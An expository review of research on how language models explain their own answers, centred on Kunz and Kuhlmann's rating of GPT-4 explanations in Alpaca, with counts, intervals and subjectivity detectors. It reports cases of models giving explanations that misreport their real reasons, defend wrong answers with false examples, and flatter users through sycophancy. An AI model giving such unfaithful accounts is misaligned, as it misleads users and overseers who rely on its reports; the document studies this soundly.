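# Subjective and Misleading Content in the Explanations Language Models Give for Their Own Answers

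## What self-generated explanations are and how they can fail

A self-generated explanation, also called a self-explanation or a rationale, is text in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. Instruction-following models often write such explanations, frequently without being asked. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) reproduce a typical case in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*. The instruction was to mark as true or false the statement that all atoms of the same element have the same mass. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered "False" and added that atoms of one element have the same number of protons but can differ in their number of neutrons, and that these variants, called isotopes, have different masses.

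The answer and the chemistry are both correct. A reader who had never heard of isotopes now has a good reason to accept the answer. But the reader may also take the explanation as an account of how GPT-4 arrived at "False", and the text offers no evidence for that. GPT-4 may have used the facts about neutrons, or it may have recalled the answer because this quiz question and its answer appeared many times in its training text.

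### How a model writes an explanation

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. The model uses this same procedure to produce an answer, such as "False", and to explain it.

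The order of answer and explanation matters, though. Write *x* for the question, *y* for the answer and *z* for the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two orders as follows:

- Predict, then explain: draw *y* from p(*y* | *x*), then draw *z* from p(*z* | *x*, *y*).
- Explain, then predict: draw *z* from p(*z* | *x*), then draw *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *z*).

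When a model answers first, as GPT-4 did about the atoms, the written explanation cannot have influenced the answer. When a model writes out intermediate steps first, a practice called chain-of-thought, those steps become part of the input from which it computes the answer. The steps can then influence the answer, but they need not, because the model may lean towards an answer from the question alone and then write steps that lead to it. Many current models do both, writing a long reasoning trace before the answer and a short explanation for the user after it.

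Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that an explanation is just another run of next-token prediction, and that a true account of the mechanism would have to refer to the parameters, activations or training data behind the answer. If the model cannot consult these while it writes, its explanation cannot reflect them. The argument depends heavily on that condition. In the transformer networks behind most current models, computing each new token draws on intermediate values from earlier tokens, including those in the answer. Some trace of how the answer arose is therefore available to the model, and whether models use it is an empirical question.

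The evidence so far is mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), "predictor" models tried to guess how another model would behave. For the best-performing models, seeing that model's explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong guesses. This shows that the explanations carry information about behaviour, but it doesn't prove introspection, since a model could have learned which reasons usually go with which choices. The same work also found a bad failure. A model explained its choice in a driving dilemma involving pedestrians, then contradicted that explanation by choosing to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on that question.

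### Where the habit of explaining comes from

A base model has learned only to predict text, usually from a large collection of web pages, books and code. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Its training text contains many explanations, from textbooks, forums and arguments, so it can already write text that resembles an explanation, but it has no particular tendency to do so for a user's benefit.

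Instruction fine-tuning is further training on instructions paired with helpful answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token. If the answers tend to include reasons, the model learns to add reasons unasked. Multi-domain instruction data mix many kinds of task, such as maths, code, grammar, classification and factual questions, so the model learns to do this widely. The reasons in the data are justifications that some person or another model found fitting, and none of them describes the computation inside the network being trained.

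Preference training rewards answers that people rate higher. In a common version, raters compare two answers to the same instruction, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. Raters see the explanation but not the computation behind it, so this training can directly reward an explanation for being convincing but can hardly reward it for honestly reporting the model's reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) says self-generated explanations are convincing partly because models are trained to give coherent, helpful replies and partly because of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users.

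### Subjective explanations and misleading ones

A subjective explanation rests on opinion, taste, personal experience or a contested value judgement. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example of recommending a visit to Lisbon for its beautiful architecture and great food. This is a good reason when it comes from a friend who has been there, and a holiday recommendation seems to need some reason of this kind. A language model hasn't been there, so it is passing on other people's taste. This need not mislead anyone if the wording makes clear that it is opinion, but it can if the opinion is presented as fact.

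A misleading explanation is one likely to give its reader a false belief about the answer, the world or the model's reasons. Published definitions differ slightly. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, require an explanation to be both inaccurate and persuasive, which excludes errors that convince no one. Kunz and Kuhlmann told their annotators to look for elements that are wrong or irrelevant and can therefore mislead the user. Annotators can apply that test to the answer and the stated facts, but not to the model's reasons, which they cannot see.

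There are three ways for an explanation to mislead, and they call for different evidence.

An explanation can defend a wrong answer. Kunz and Kuhlmann make this point about human explainers with the sum 0.5 + 0.5 × 10. Someone who works from left to right gets 10 and can explain that 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, and 1 × 10 is 10. The correct result is 5.5, because multiplication comes before addition, but a listener who doesn't know the convention will find the explanation clear and complete.

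An explanation can give false or irrelevant support for a right answer. Maes and colleagues imagine a system that suggests *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* because it is "also in Paris". The suggestion may be excellent, since both are spy films with plenty of action, but the link through Paris is a factual error, and the viewer comes away believing it.

An explanation can also misreport the model's own reasons. In another of their examples, the system's explanation for recommending *The Bourne Identity* is that it is an action film with a spy protagonist, like others the viewer enjoys. This description of the film is accurate, but the system uses collaborative filtering, which recommends whatever people with similar tastes have liked, so the spy played no part. Fact-checking the description would not reveal the error.

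### Why a good explanation proves so little

Three properties are easy to run together here. Correctness concerns the answer. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reports what produced the model's answer. A small invented example shows how far they come apart. Suppose someone asks a model which weighs more, a litre of water or a litre of cooking oil. (Water does; oil floats on it.)

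| Answer | Explanation | What produced the answer | Reasons reported truly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water (right) | "Water is denser." | Information about density | Yes |
| Water (right) | "Water is denser." | A lean towards the first option, here water | No |
| Oil (wrong) | "Thicker liquids are heavier." | A learned link between thick and heavy | Yes |
| Oil (wrong) | "Thicker liquids are heavier." | A lean towards the first option, here oil | No |

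The two water explanations are identical, so reading them can't show which one is faithful, but changing the question might. If the model switches its answer to oil when oil comes first, and its explanation never mentions the order, then density did not decide the answer. Researchers call this a counterfactual test. They change the input, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the change.

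Plausibility does not depend on either of the other two. "Thicker liquids are heavier" will convince some readers but not a cook who has watched oil float. In the second row, the explanation "Water, because you mentioned it first" would be entirely faithful and accompany a correct answer, but it would persuade nobody. Herrewijnen and colleagues worry most about explanations that convince while hiding what drove the answer, because users who are convinced have no reason to look further.

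### What models may have picked up from people

All of this is also true of human explanations. Kunz and Kuhlmann hypothesise that language models take on the common properties of human explanations because their training text contains so many of them, and psychologists have documented for decades how partial human explanations are.

When people explain an event, they leave out most of its causes. Lombrozo (2006), in *The structure and function of explanations*, gives the example of a forest fire, which we explain by mentioning the lightning but not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. This selectivity, or naming only some of the factors that bear on an answer, is mostly a virtue because a complete list of causes would be useless. But Lombrozo also warns that explanations draw on what the explainer already believes, so an explanation built on false beliefs can keep an error going.

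Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and found that people give only some of the causes when they explain an event, and that their choice of causes is biased. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they pick the one or two causes that account for the difference. They also fit the explanation to what they think the listener believes. Because explanations are part of a conversation, a good explanation for a listener may not be a good record of a process.

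People also overestimate how much they can explain. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations for four of them. Their ratings fell afterwards. The overestimate was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

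*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) describes the closest human parallel to an unfaithful model explanation. People can supply reasons for wrong answers, and their reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. In admissions decisions, for instance, people may cite legitimate information to justify a preference based on race. Such text looks exactly like honest explanation, and a model that learns to predict text has no label distinguishing the two.

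The inheritance hypothesis fits the form of model explanations well, but a model could also misreport its reasons simply because nothing in its training rewarded accurate reports, regardless of how people explain themselves.

### Models trained to explain one task

Researchers used to train models to explain their answers on one task at a time. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) counted 65 datasets of explanations, each tied to a particular task and most from human annotators. The explanations justify the true label, the answer that the dataset treats as correct.

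The largest free-text collection in their review is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), for which crowd workers explained about 570,000 pairs of sentences. In each pair, the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open, and the workers saw the correct label before they wrote. One pair described an adult who "holds a stick" and an adult who walks away "empty-handed", and a worker explained the contradiction by noting that holding a stick takes hands. Many workers used templates such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", so the team had 11% of the explanations rewritten. After that, the error rate was still 9.62% overall and nearly 20% for pairs where the first sentence implies the second.

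Camburu and colleagues then trained some models to predict before explaining and others to explain before predicting. The model that predicted first chose the right label 83.96% of the time, but in a small hand-checked sample of pairs it had labelled correctly, only 34.68% of its explanations were correct. The better of two models that explained first reached 81.71% on labels and 64.27% on explanations. I would not read too much into the gap, because the team had selected the predict-first model for its label accuracy alone. During training, that model received the true label and learned to justify it. In use, it received its own prediction and justified that, even when it was wrong. A model trained only on explanations of correct answers can therefore learn to defend wrong ones. In one case, the predict-first model overlooked part of a sentence, chose the wrong label, and gave an otherwise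 sound explanation for it.

CoS-E, short for Common Sense Explanations, did something similar for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Its first version covers 8,560 questions. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, showed annotators each question with its correct choice and asked why that choice was the most appropriate. To have a language model generate explanations before an answer, which they called reasoning, the researchers ended its input with "commonsense says". To generate them afterwards, which they called rationalization, they ended the input with the answer and the word "because". Supplying the reasoning to a separate model that chose the answers raised its accuracy on development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, so these explanations contained something useful.

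Such models had a fixed task, a known set of answers and human explanations to compare against. A current general model will explain diet advice, code and punctuation in the same conversation, typically without having trained on a dataset built to teach explanation. There is usually no reference explanation to score its explanations against, so finding out how often they go wrong starts with people reading them.

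## How often the failures appeared in one instruction dataset

Kunz and Kuhlmann had three people read 200 answers and judge the explanations in them. The answers came from a version of Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions, in which GPT-4 wrote the answers. Developers fine-tune other models on Alpaca, and Kunz and Kuhlmann expect those models to pick up its habits of explanation. The paper's counts of failures are historical, since GPT-4 dates from 2023, and they need careful handling because the paper contains two conflicting sets.

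### Which instructions the raters saw

Kunz and Kuhlmann shuffled the dataset and kept instructions whose answers they thought could benefit from an explanation. They discarded 500 before they had their 200, dropping requests for creative writing ("Write two lines of iambic pentameter"), very simple factual questions ("Who wrote *Harry Potter*?") and instructions too unclear for the model to follow. The 200 are not a random sample of Alpaca, so any rate computed from them describes only the two in seven instructions that these researchers thought worth explaining, and other researchers might have picked differently.

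They then sorted the 200 into six categories:

- Facts and lists (92): requests for a fact, a list of facts or suggestions.
- Text classification (29): requests to put a sentence into a category.
- Coding assistance (27): requests for working code.
- Maths problems (26).
- Grammar and language (19): requests to correct or improve a text, or to find its errors.
- Other (7).

Facts and lists make up almost half the sample, so the overall rates depend heavily on that category.

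### What the raters had to decide

The three raters were experts on language models, held master's degrees and lived in Sweden, according to the version of the paper in the proceedings of the *Third Workshop on Bridging Human–Computer Interaction and Natural Language Processing* (2024). They answered yes or no to six questions about each instruction and its output, beginning with "Does the output contain an explanation for the prediction?" They also had to imagine themselves in the model's place. "Would you give an explanation/justify your reasoning", the questionnaire continued, "if you were asked this question by a friend?" When a rater had found an explanation, four more questions followed:

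- "Does the explanation list contributing factors?"
- "Does the explanation include subjective or biased criteria?"
- "Does the explanation include illustrative elements (e.g. examples)?"
- "Is the explanation misleading (e.g. arguing for a label that is wrong)?"

Kunz and Kuhlmann counted a property as present when at least two of the three raters answered yes.

Raters had written guidance on each question, which defined "contributing factors" as reasons that help to make the answer true, whether or not the list was complete. Kunz and Kuhlmann treat a yes as a sign of selectivity, but a rater could also say yes to an explanation that left nothing out, so the count may overstate how many explanations were selective. In their example, GPT-4 was asked to name three people who made significant contributions to robotics. It supported each name with a few achievements, such as Masahiro Mori's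 idea of the "uncanny valley", and all three raters marked these as contributing factors. This explanation was selective, since the three roboticists have surely done other things as well.

Illustrative elements make the reasoning easier to follow without adding a reason. When someone asked which verb goes with "inevitable", GPT-4 answered "to be", listed some alternatives and gave example sentences. The sentences show how people use the word, but they don't explain why those verbs are right.

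Under the guidance on subjectivity, raters were to look for reasons that result from subjective experience. The question itself is broader because it also mentions bias. A contested value judgement stated as fact could therefore pass, since it need not come from anyone's experience. Raters also can't see why a model gave its answer, so a low count of misleading explanations is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

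The questionnaire originally had a seventh question, on whether the explanation took common-sense concepts for granted. Kunz and Kuhlmann dropped it because the raters disagreed so much. For the answer about atoms and isotopes, two raters thought the explanation relied on the unstated fact that neutrons have mass. The third thought a reader would either know this or work it out from the text.

### How often GPT-4 explained its answers

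At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of the 200 answers, or 68.5%. On average, each of the three raters found one in 64.3%.

| Category | Instructions | GPT-4 explained | Raters would explain | Average answer length (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts and lists | 92 | 80 (87%) | 78 (85%) | 168 |
| Maths problems | 26 | 19 (73%) | 11 (42%) | 77 |
| Coding assistance | 27 | 17 (63%) | 12 (44%) | 110 |
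| Text classification | 29 | 11 (38%) | 12 (41%) | 24 |
| Grammar and language | 19 | 6 (32%) | 7 (37%) | 30 |
| All, including "other" | 200 | 137 (68.5%) | 125 (62.5%) | 113 |

Overall, GPT-4 explained its answers about as often as the raters would have, but the raters varied a lot. One would have explained half of the answers and another almost three-quarters. Kunz and Kuhlmann also measured whether GPT-4 explained the same answers as each rater would have. They used Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement between two sets of yes-or-no judgements and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values for the three raters were 0.58, 0.48 and 0.70. GPT-4 differed most clearly from the raters in maths and code, where it gave explanations much more often than they said they would.

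People may not actually tell a friend what they say they would. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge this and suggest a more natural test in which people are asked the same questions and their answers are checked for explanations.

### What the explanations contained

The paper's second table breaks the explanations down by property, again under the two-of-three rule. (The number of explanations in three of the categories differs by one between the paper's two tables.)

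| Category | Explanations | Contributing factors | Illustrative elements | Subjective | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts and lists | 81 | 64 | 63 | 1 | 0 |
| Maths problems | 19 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding assistance | 16 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Text classification | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grammar and language | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All, including "other" | 137 | 79 | 86 | 1 | 0 |

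Almost four in five explanations of facts and lists name contributing factors, compared with roughly one in four of the other explanations. Kunz and Kuhlmann seem right to suggest that maths and code often allow a complete chain of reasoning, while questions about nutrition or climate have too many relevant causes for a short answer. They also suggest that illustrations are common in maths and code because examples help people with abstract reasoning. The coding explanations support this, since 10 of 16 include illustrations, but the maths explanations don't, since only 3 of 19 do.

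The paper's example of a subjective explanation is mild. Asked for the main advantages of learning to code, GPT-4 gave four fairly practical ones, such as job opportunities and problem-solving, and then added personal satisfaction, calling coding an empowering and rewarding skill. Two of the three raters marked this as subjective, and Kunz and Kuhlmann object that GPT-4 made no allowance for people who don't feel that way. The explanation presents opinion as fact, but most readers will recognise this and few will be harmed by it.

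### Two conflicting sets of counts

In the text beside that table, Kunz and Kuhlmann report different totals for all four properties. They count 8 subjective explanations instead of the table's 1, and 1 misleading explanation instead of none. Their count for selectivity is 61 instead of 79, and for illustrative elements 58 instead of 86, so selectivity replaces illustrative elements as the most common property.

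Kunz and Kuhlmann give no margins of error. The ranges below are 95% Wilson intervals, which show the true rates consistent with an observed count and work reasonably well for small counts. The count of zero instead has an upper limit, calculated from the chance of finding no cases among 137 explanations, which is (1 − *p*)^137 if the true rate is *p*. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 2.2%, and a higher rate would make a count of zero less likely.

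| Property | Count in the table | Rate | Count in the text | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributing factors | 79 | 58% (49–66%) | 61 | 45% (36–53%) |
| Illustrative elements | 86 | 63% (54–70%) | 58 | 42% (34–51%) |
| Subjective | 1 | 0.7% (0.1–4.0%) | 8 | 5.8% (3.0–11.1%) |
| Misleading | 0 | 0% (at most 2.2%) | 1 | 0.7% (0.1–4.0%) |

Different agreement rules can't fully explain why the counts in the text and the table differ. If one set of counts required two yes votes and the other only one, the looser rule would give equal or higher counts for all four properties. But the text has higher counts than the table for subjective and misleading explanations and lower counts for the other two.

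For subjective and misleading explanations, the rest of the paper fits the table better. Just after reporting 8 subjective explanations, Kunz and Kuhlmann write that facts and lists contain the only subjective one among the categories. The other seven would then have to come from the "other" category, which has only five explanations. In the appendix, they say they chose examples with the highest available agreement between raters, and their example of a misleading explanation had only one vote at first. If that was the highest agreement available, no explanation got two votes for being misleading, and the table's zero is correct.

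This is good evidence but not proof. The conflict appears in both the February 2024 preprint and the version published that June. Kunz's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2024), describes both failures as rare but gives no counts. Recounting the individual ratings, for which the paper names a public repository, would settle the matter. Until then, the rate of subjective explanations in this sample is somewhere between 0.7% and 5.8%, before allowing for chance.

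One smaller error is in the share of classification answers with an explanation, which the text gives as 11 out of 24, or 46%. The category has 29 instructions, so the correct share is 11 out of 29, or 38%. The 24 is probably the average answer length, copied from the wrong column.

### A search pattern that misses its own examples

The misleading explanation in the appendix concerns a regular expression, a pattern that software uses to search text. The instruction was to write one that finds all words with three consonants and one vowel. GPT-4 offered this:

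`\b[^aeiou\s]{3}[aeiou]\b`

The `\b` at each end marks the edge of a word. `[^aeiou\s]` matches any character except a space or one of the five listed vowels, and `{3}` requires three such characters in a row. `[aeiou]` then requires one vowel. GPT-4 described each of these parts more or less correctly, then said the pattern would match "milk", "help" and "desk" but not "hello", "world" or "me".

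The pattern requires the vowel to come last, so it matches none of the three words that GPT-4 gave as successes, though GPT-4 was right that it doesn't match the other three. A match has to begin at the edge of the word, and the second character must be a non-vowel like the first, so "milk" fails at the *i*. "Help" and "desk" fail at the same point because their second letter is *e*. The pattern does match "type" and "byte", because *y* isn't on its list of vowels, and "123a", because digits aren't on the list either. A correct pattern would have to accept only letters and allow the vowel in any of the four positions.

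The answer is wrong, and the explanation supports it with false examples. Yet the explanation also contains what a reader needs to find the mistake. GPT-4 wrote that the first part of the pattern matches three consecutive consonants, which "milk" does not have. But "milk" does have three consonants and one vowel, so a reader who checks the examples against the instruction instead of the pattern will find nothing wrong.

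### What a majority vote misses

Only one of the three raters noticed the error, but the other two agreed once someone pointed it out. Under a two-of-three rule, this explanation doesn't count as misleading based on the original votes, but it does if the later agreement is included. This may be why the text reports one misleading explanation and the table reports none.

A simple calculation shows how much such a rule can hide. Suppose that each rater notices a given error with probability *q*, independently of the others. At least two of the three notice it with probability

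3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³.

If each rater notices an error with probability *q* = 1/3, the chance that at least two of the three notice it is 7/27, or about 26%. The chance that at least one notices is 19/27, or about 70%, so the vote would discard nearly two-thirds of the errors that at least one rater had noticed. If each rater notices four errors in five, at least two of them notice about 90%. Three raters voting do better than one rater alone when *q* is above one-half, and worse when it is below.

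The one-third figure comes from a single example, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of the raters' accuracy. In practice, the raters' chances of catching an error would not be independent, because some errors are obvious and others obscure. That would raise the 26% figure somewhat, but the vote would still miss more than half of the errors. Under the simple assumptions, finding no misleading explanations among 137 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, rather than 2.2%.

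The two raters probably had enough expertise, since they saw the problem when someone showed it to them. Kunz's thesis cites earlier research which found that human ratings of text depend on surface qualities such as fluency, and that raters differ in their attention to detail. GPT-4's explanation is fluent and neatly laid out, and testing it takes some patience.

Voting makes more sense for questions of judgement, such as whether calling a skill "rewarding" is subjective, than for errors that someone can prove. For example, running the pattern on the word "milk" takes a few seconds and would give better evidence than any number of votes.

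One alternative is to have a person check every rationale that even a single judge marks as faulty. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), OpenAI's later model GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning in 360 machine-written rationales, 20 from each of 18 datasets, helped to reach the correct answer. It marked one as unhelpful, but a person examined that rationale and found that GPT-4o was mistaken. This method removes false alarms, but the person checked only the rationale that GPT-4o had marked, so the resulting pass rate of 360 out of 360 could still include errors that GPT-4o overlooked.

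### How far the counts can be taken

Kunz and Kuhlmann think Alpaca itself is the likely reason they found so few misleading explanations. A language model wrote the instructions, so they probably resemble text that was common in GPT-4's training. GPT-4 is therefore likely to answer them correctly, which leaves few wrong answers for a misleading explanation to support. When they tried a sum with less common numbers, they got a wrong answer and a misleading explanation for it, though this was a single trial.

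The overall rate of misleading explanations combines separate things:

P(misleading) = P(wrong) × P(misleading | wrong) + P(right) × P(misleading | right).

If a model gave a misleading explanation for every wrong answer and a good one for every right answer, 1% of its explanations would be misleading on questions where its error rate is 1%, and 30% where its error rate is 30%. A low count of misleading explanations on easy questions therefore provides almost no information about how often explanations mislead when the answer is wrong, which is what matters to someone with a hard question.

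Easy questions may also reduce the number of subjective explanations. In *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025), a language model graded students' answers and explained its grades. When its grade matched the human one, annotators found that 96% of the explanations in one dataset and 76% in another followed the grading rubric. When the grades differed, the model's explanations seemed to rely more on subjective matters such as clarity or communication skills. The disagreement may not have caused the subjectivity, since an answer that is hard to grade could produce both. Still, if subjective explanations tend to appear where the right answer is disputed, a dataset with few disputed answers will contain few of them. Kunz and Kuhlmann attribute the low number to GPT-4's training, which probably discouraged bias.

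The researchers list several further limits. They studied one proprietary model, and OpenAI has confirmed little about its training. All the instructions were in English, and the explanations probably reflect the norms of the English-speaking world. The researchers expect the rates to differ for other subjects and other kinds of instruction. The raters also had similar backgrounds, which matters most for subjectivity because people don't easily notice opinions they share. For example, the raters were language-model experts, who may not readily recognize "coding is rewarding" as an opinion.

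The study also has no comparison group. Kunz and Kuhlmann didn't give the 200 instructions to a base model or to a model fine-tuned on narrower data, so the low rates can't show that multi-domain instruction data reduced either failure. The rates describe the explanations that a model fine-tuned on Alpaca would learn from. Those explanations contain many listed reasons and examples, few open opinions, and few errors, or at least few that are easy to spot.

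As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the questionnaire, either on newer models or on questions from real users. Later work has cited the main finding without the numbers. For example, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) mentions that subjective and misleading explanations were less frequent than selectivity and illustration, which is true of both sets of counts. The closest work to a larger follow-up is *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a collection of 24,000 explanations from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alongside explanations by people. It classifies explanations by type and as good or bad, so it doesn't give rates for subjective or misleading ones. But it deliberately includes explanations of wrong answers, of which Alpaca could supply few, if any.

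## Opinion and personal judgement in explanations

Kunz and Kuhlmann asked raters one yes-or-no question about whether each explanation was subjective, and the raters answered yes for few of those in Alpaca. But that question covers at least four kinds of content, and a method that detects one kind can miss another completely.

### Four forms of opinion

Claims to personal experience are the easiest form of subjective content to recognise. If a model recommends a café because "I always feel at home there", the reason is false as well as subjective, since the model has never been to a café.

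A model can also express an opinion without saying "I think", by stating an evaluation as if it were a fact. *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (Antici, Galassi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a travel writer who calls a destination's Greek salads "simply on another level", a claim that no measurement could settle.

Other explanations are worded neutrally but still express an opinion, because the reader has to share a particular value to agree with them. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) had nine language models choose the better of two arguments on a controversial topic and give a rationale. In one pair, both arguments opposed mandatory flu vaccination; one appealed to bodily autonomy "regardless of societal harms", and the other warned that forcing people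 could make them distrust medicine as a whole. A model chose the appeal to autonomy because it offered "a clear ethical principle", though its rationale also described the warning as valid. Someone who cares more about consequences than principles could accept every factual statement in that rationale and still choose the other argument.

The same rationale ends with the suggestion that the warning may be less persuasive, which is a vague criterion. Explanations for tasks that call for judgement, such as grading essays or ranking arguments, tend to use words like "persuasive", "clear" and "insightful". These may describe real qualities, but without a stated standard they can support almost any verdict. There were only 30 pairs out of 400 in which all nine models chose the argument that human annotators had preferred, although the weaker models probably lowered that number.

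### One answer, sentence by sentence

Two of Kunz and Kuhlmann's three raters found subjective content in GPT-4's answer about the advantages of learning to code. Reading the answer sentence by sentence shows how a careful rater could have agreed with them or with the third rater.

| Statement in the answer | Case for calling it subjective | Case against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is "high demand" for programmers | Weak | Job figures can confirm or refute it |
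| The jobs are "lucrative and stable" | How much pay counts as lucrative is a judgement | Pay and job losses are measurable |
| Problem-solving skills carry over to many areas of life | Weak | Researchers could test it, even if the result is uncertain |
| "Coding puts you in control" | It is a figure of speech that promotes coding | It loosely describes automating a task |
| Coding can bring "immense personal satisfaction" | "Immense" rates a feeling | "Can" makes it true if it holds for some people |
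| Coding is "empowering and rewarding" | It turns a personal reaction into a property of coding | Weak |
| Coding is a "valuable skill" | It leaves open for whom | It follows from the job benefits |

GPT-4 reports no experience in the answer, so a rater who followed the written guidance strictly could answer no even for "empowering and rewarding", while a rater who followed the broader question could answer yes. Two raters could also answer yes because of different sentences, and their votes would count as agreement.

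The statement about high demand could be out of date, which would make it an error rather than an opinion. Raters who confuse the two will count some factual mistakes as subjective.

### Opinion that the user asked for

Asking for the "main advantages" of something invites an evaluation, so some opinion in the answer is fair. Whether the user asked for an opinion is separate from whether the model presents it as one. If a user asks which of two poems is better, "the second, if you like strange images" is a useful reply, but "the second is objectively stronger" misleads by presenting a judgement as fact. If the user asked only when the poem came out, calling it the poet's finest work adds an unrequested opinion and also states it as fact.

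OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) applies similar standards to politics. Its scoring rules penalise a model for presenting political opinions as its own instead of attributing them to others. They also penalise one-sided coverage where several views are legitimate, unless the user asked for one side. Attribution would help in the coding answer too, because a survey could check a claim such as "Many programmers find the work rewarding".

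### Written rules and how well people agree

Antici and colleagues wrote the most detailed public rules for labelling sentences as subjective or objective. They had seven annotators label sentences from British news articles on controversial political topics. Under their rules, a sentence is subjective if personal feelings, tastes or opinions influence its content. Signs include explicit opinions, sarcasm, exhortations such as "The West should arm Ukraine faster", insulting language and exaggeration. Opinions attributed to someone else count as objective, as do factual conclusions and questions that the writer leaves open.

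The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement among the annotators, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected from random labelling at the same overall rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

In a first trial with 270 sentences, agreement between annotators (alpha) was only 0.40. In a second trial with 70 sentences, alpha was 0.38 among annotators who saw the surrounding article and 0.53 among those who saw each sentence alone. Antici and colleagues suspect that annotators were more likely to call an ambiguous sentence subjective when the sentences around it were clearly subjective. Raters who read a whole explanation at once, as Kunz and Kuhlmann's did, may have the same tendency.

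For the final collection of 1,049 sentences, agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.51 before they discussed their differences and 0.83 afterwards. Some of that rise was automatic, since the discussion was meant to produce agreement. A third annotator decided the 89 sentences on which a pair could not agree. These make up 17% of the sentences finally labelled subjective but only 3% of those labelled objective, so the "subjective" label was much less reliable.

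Two of Antici and colleagues' rules work badly for language models. The first treats writers' reports of their own feelings as objective, because writers are the best authority on how they feel. One of their objective examples is "The second I saw him, I felt a jolt of connection." This is reasonable for a journalist, but it would also count a model's claims to personal experience as objective, and those are the claims that ought to worry a reader most. The second rule treats attributed opinions as objective, so a model can make its own evaluation count as objective by attributing it to "many experts". Rules for explanations would need to include a check that those experts exist.

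Agreement is also harder to achieve and interpret when opinion is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 explanations as subjective, with 2 in common. They agree on 94 of the 100, but alpha is only 0.37 because two people who rarely say yes will agree on most items by chance. Kunz and Kuhlmann give no agreement statistic for their subjectivity question, but it would probably have been low with so few positive votes.

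Annotators could also rate subjectivity on a continuous scale instead of choosing yes or no. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a pilot in which annotators found such a scale easy enough to use. They placed all ten opinion pieces towards the subjective end, while news stories from one of the two outlets varied widely. A scale would suit the coding answer, which is mostly practical with a little enthusiasm at the end.

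### What automatic detectors catch

The simplest detector is a list of opinion words. Antici and colleagues tried one such tool, and its agreement with their annotators was −0.21, worse than chance. Most current systems use a model trained on labelled sentences, or a general language model instructed to judge each sentence.

CheckThat! is a series of public competitions in which teams label the same text, and since 2023 it has included labelling news as subjective or objective. The usual score is macro F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (*P*, the share of the detector's uses of that label that are correct) and recall (*R*, the share of true cases that it finds) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "subjective" and "objective".

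*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 teams entered the English contest, where the best system scored 0.805 and a simple baseline scored 0.537. The best scores in other languages ranged from 0.51 for Greek to 0.85 for German. But agreement among the human annotators of the English test sentences had an alpha of only 0.43, so a system could also lose points on sentences where people disagree.

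Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025), in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, report the errors in more detail. Their development results fit a set of 484 English sentences, of which 122, or 25%, were subjective. Opinion seems to be rarer than that in Alpaca's explanations, and rarity makes false alarms a bigger problem. If a share *r* of items is subjective, and a detector has recall *R* and wrongly flags a share *F* of the objective items, then the share of its flags that are correct is

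*rR* / (*rR* + (1 − *r*)*F*).

The last column below applies this formula with *r* = 5%, assuming that *R* and *F* stay the same.

| Detector | Subjective sentences found | Correct flags in the test | Correct flags if 5% were subjective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on labelled news | 39% | 76% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a bare prompt | 67% | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with written rules | 56% | 46% | 12% |
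| GPT-4o-mini with rules and six examples | 60% | 69% | 26% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini debaters and a judge | 72% | 62% | 20% |
| Vote of five different models | 59% | 77% | 34% |

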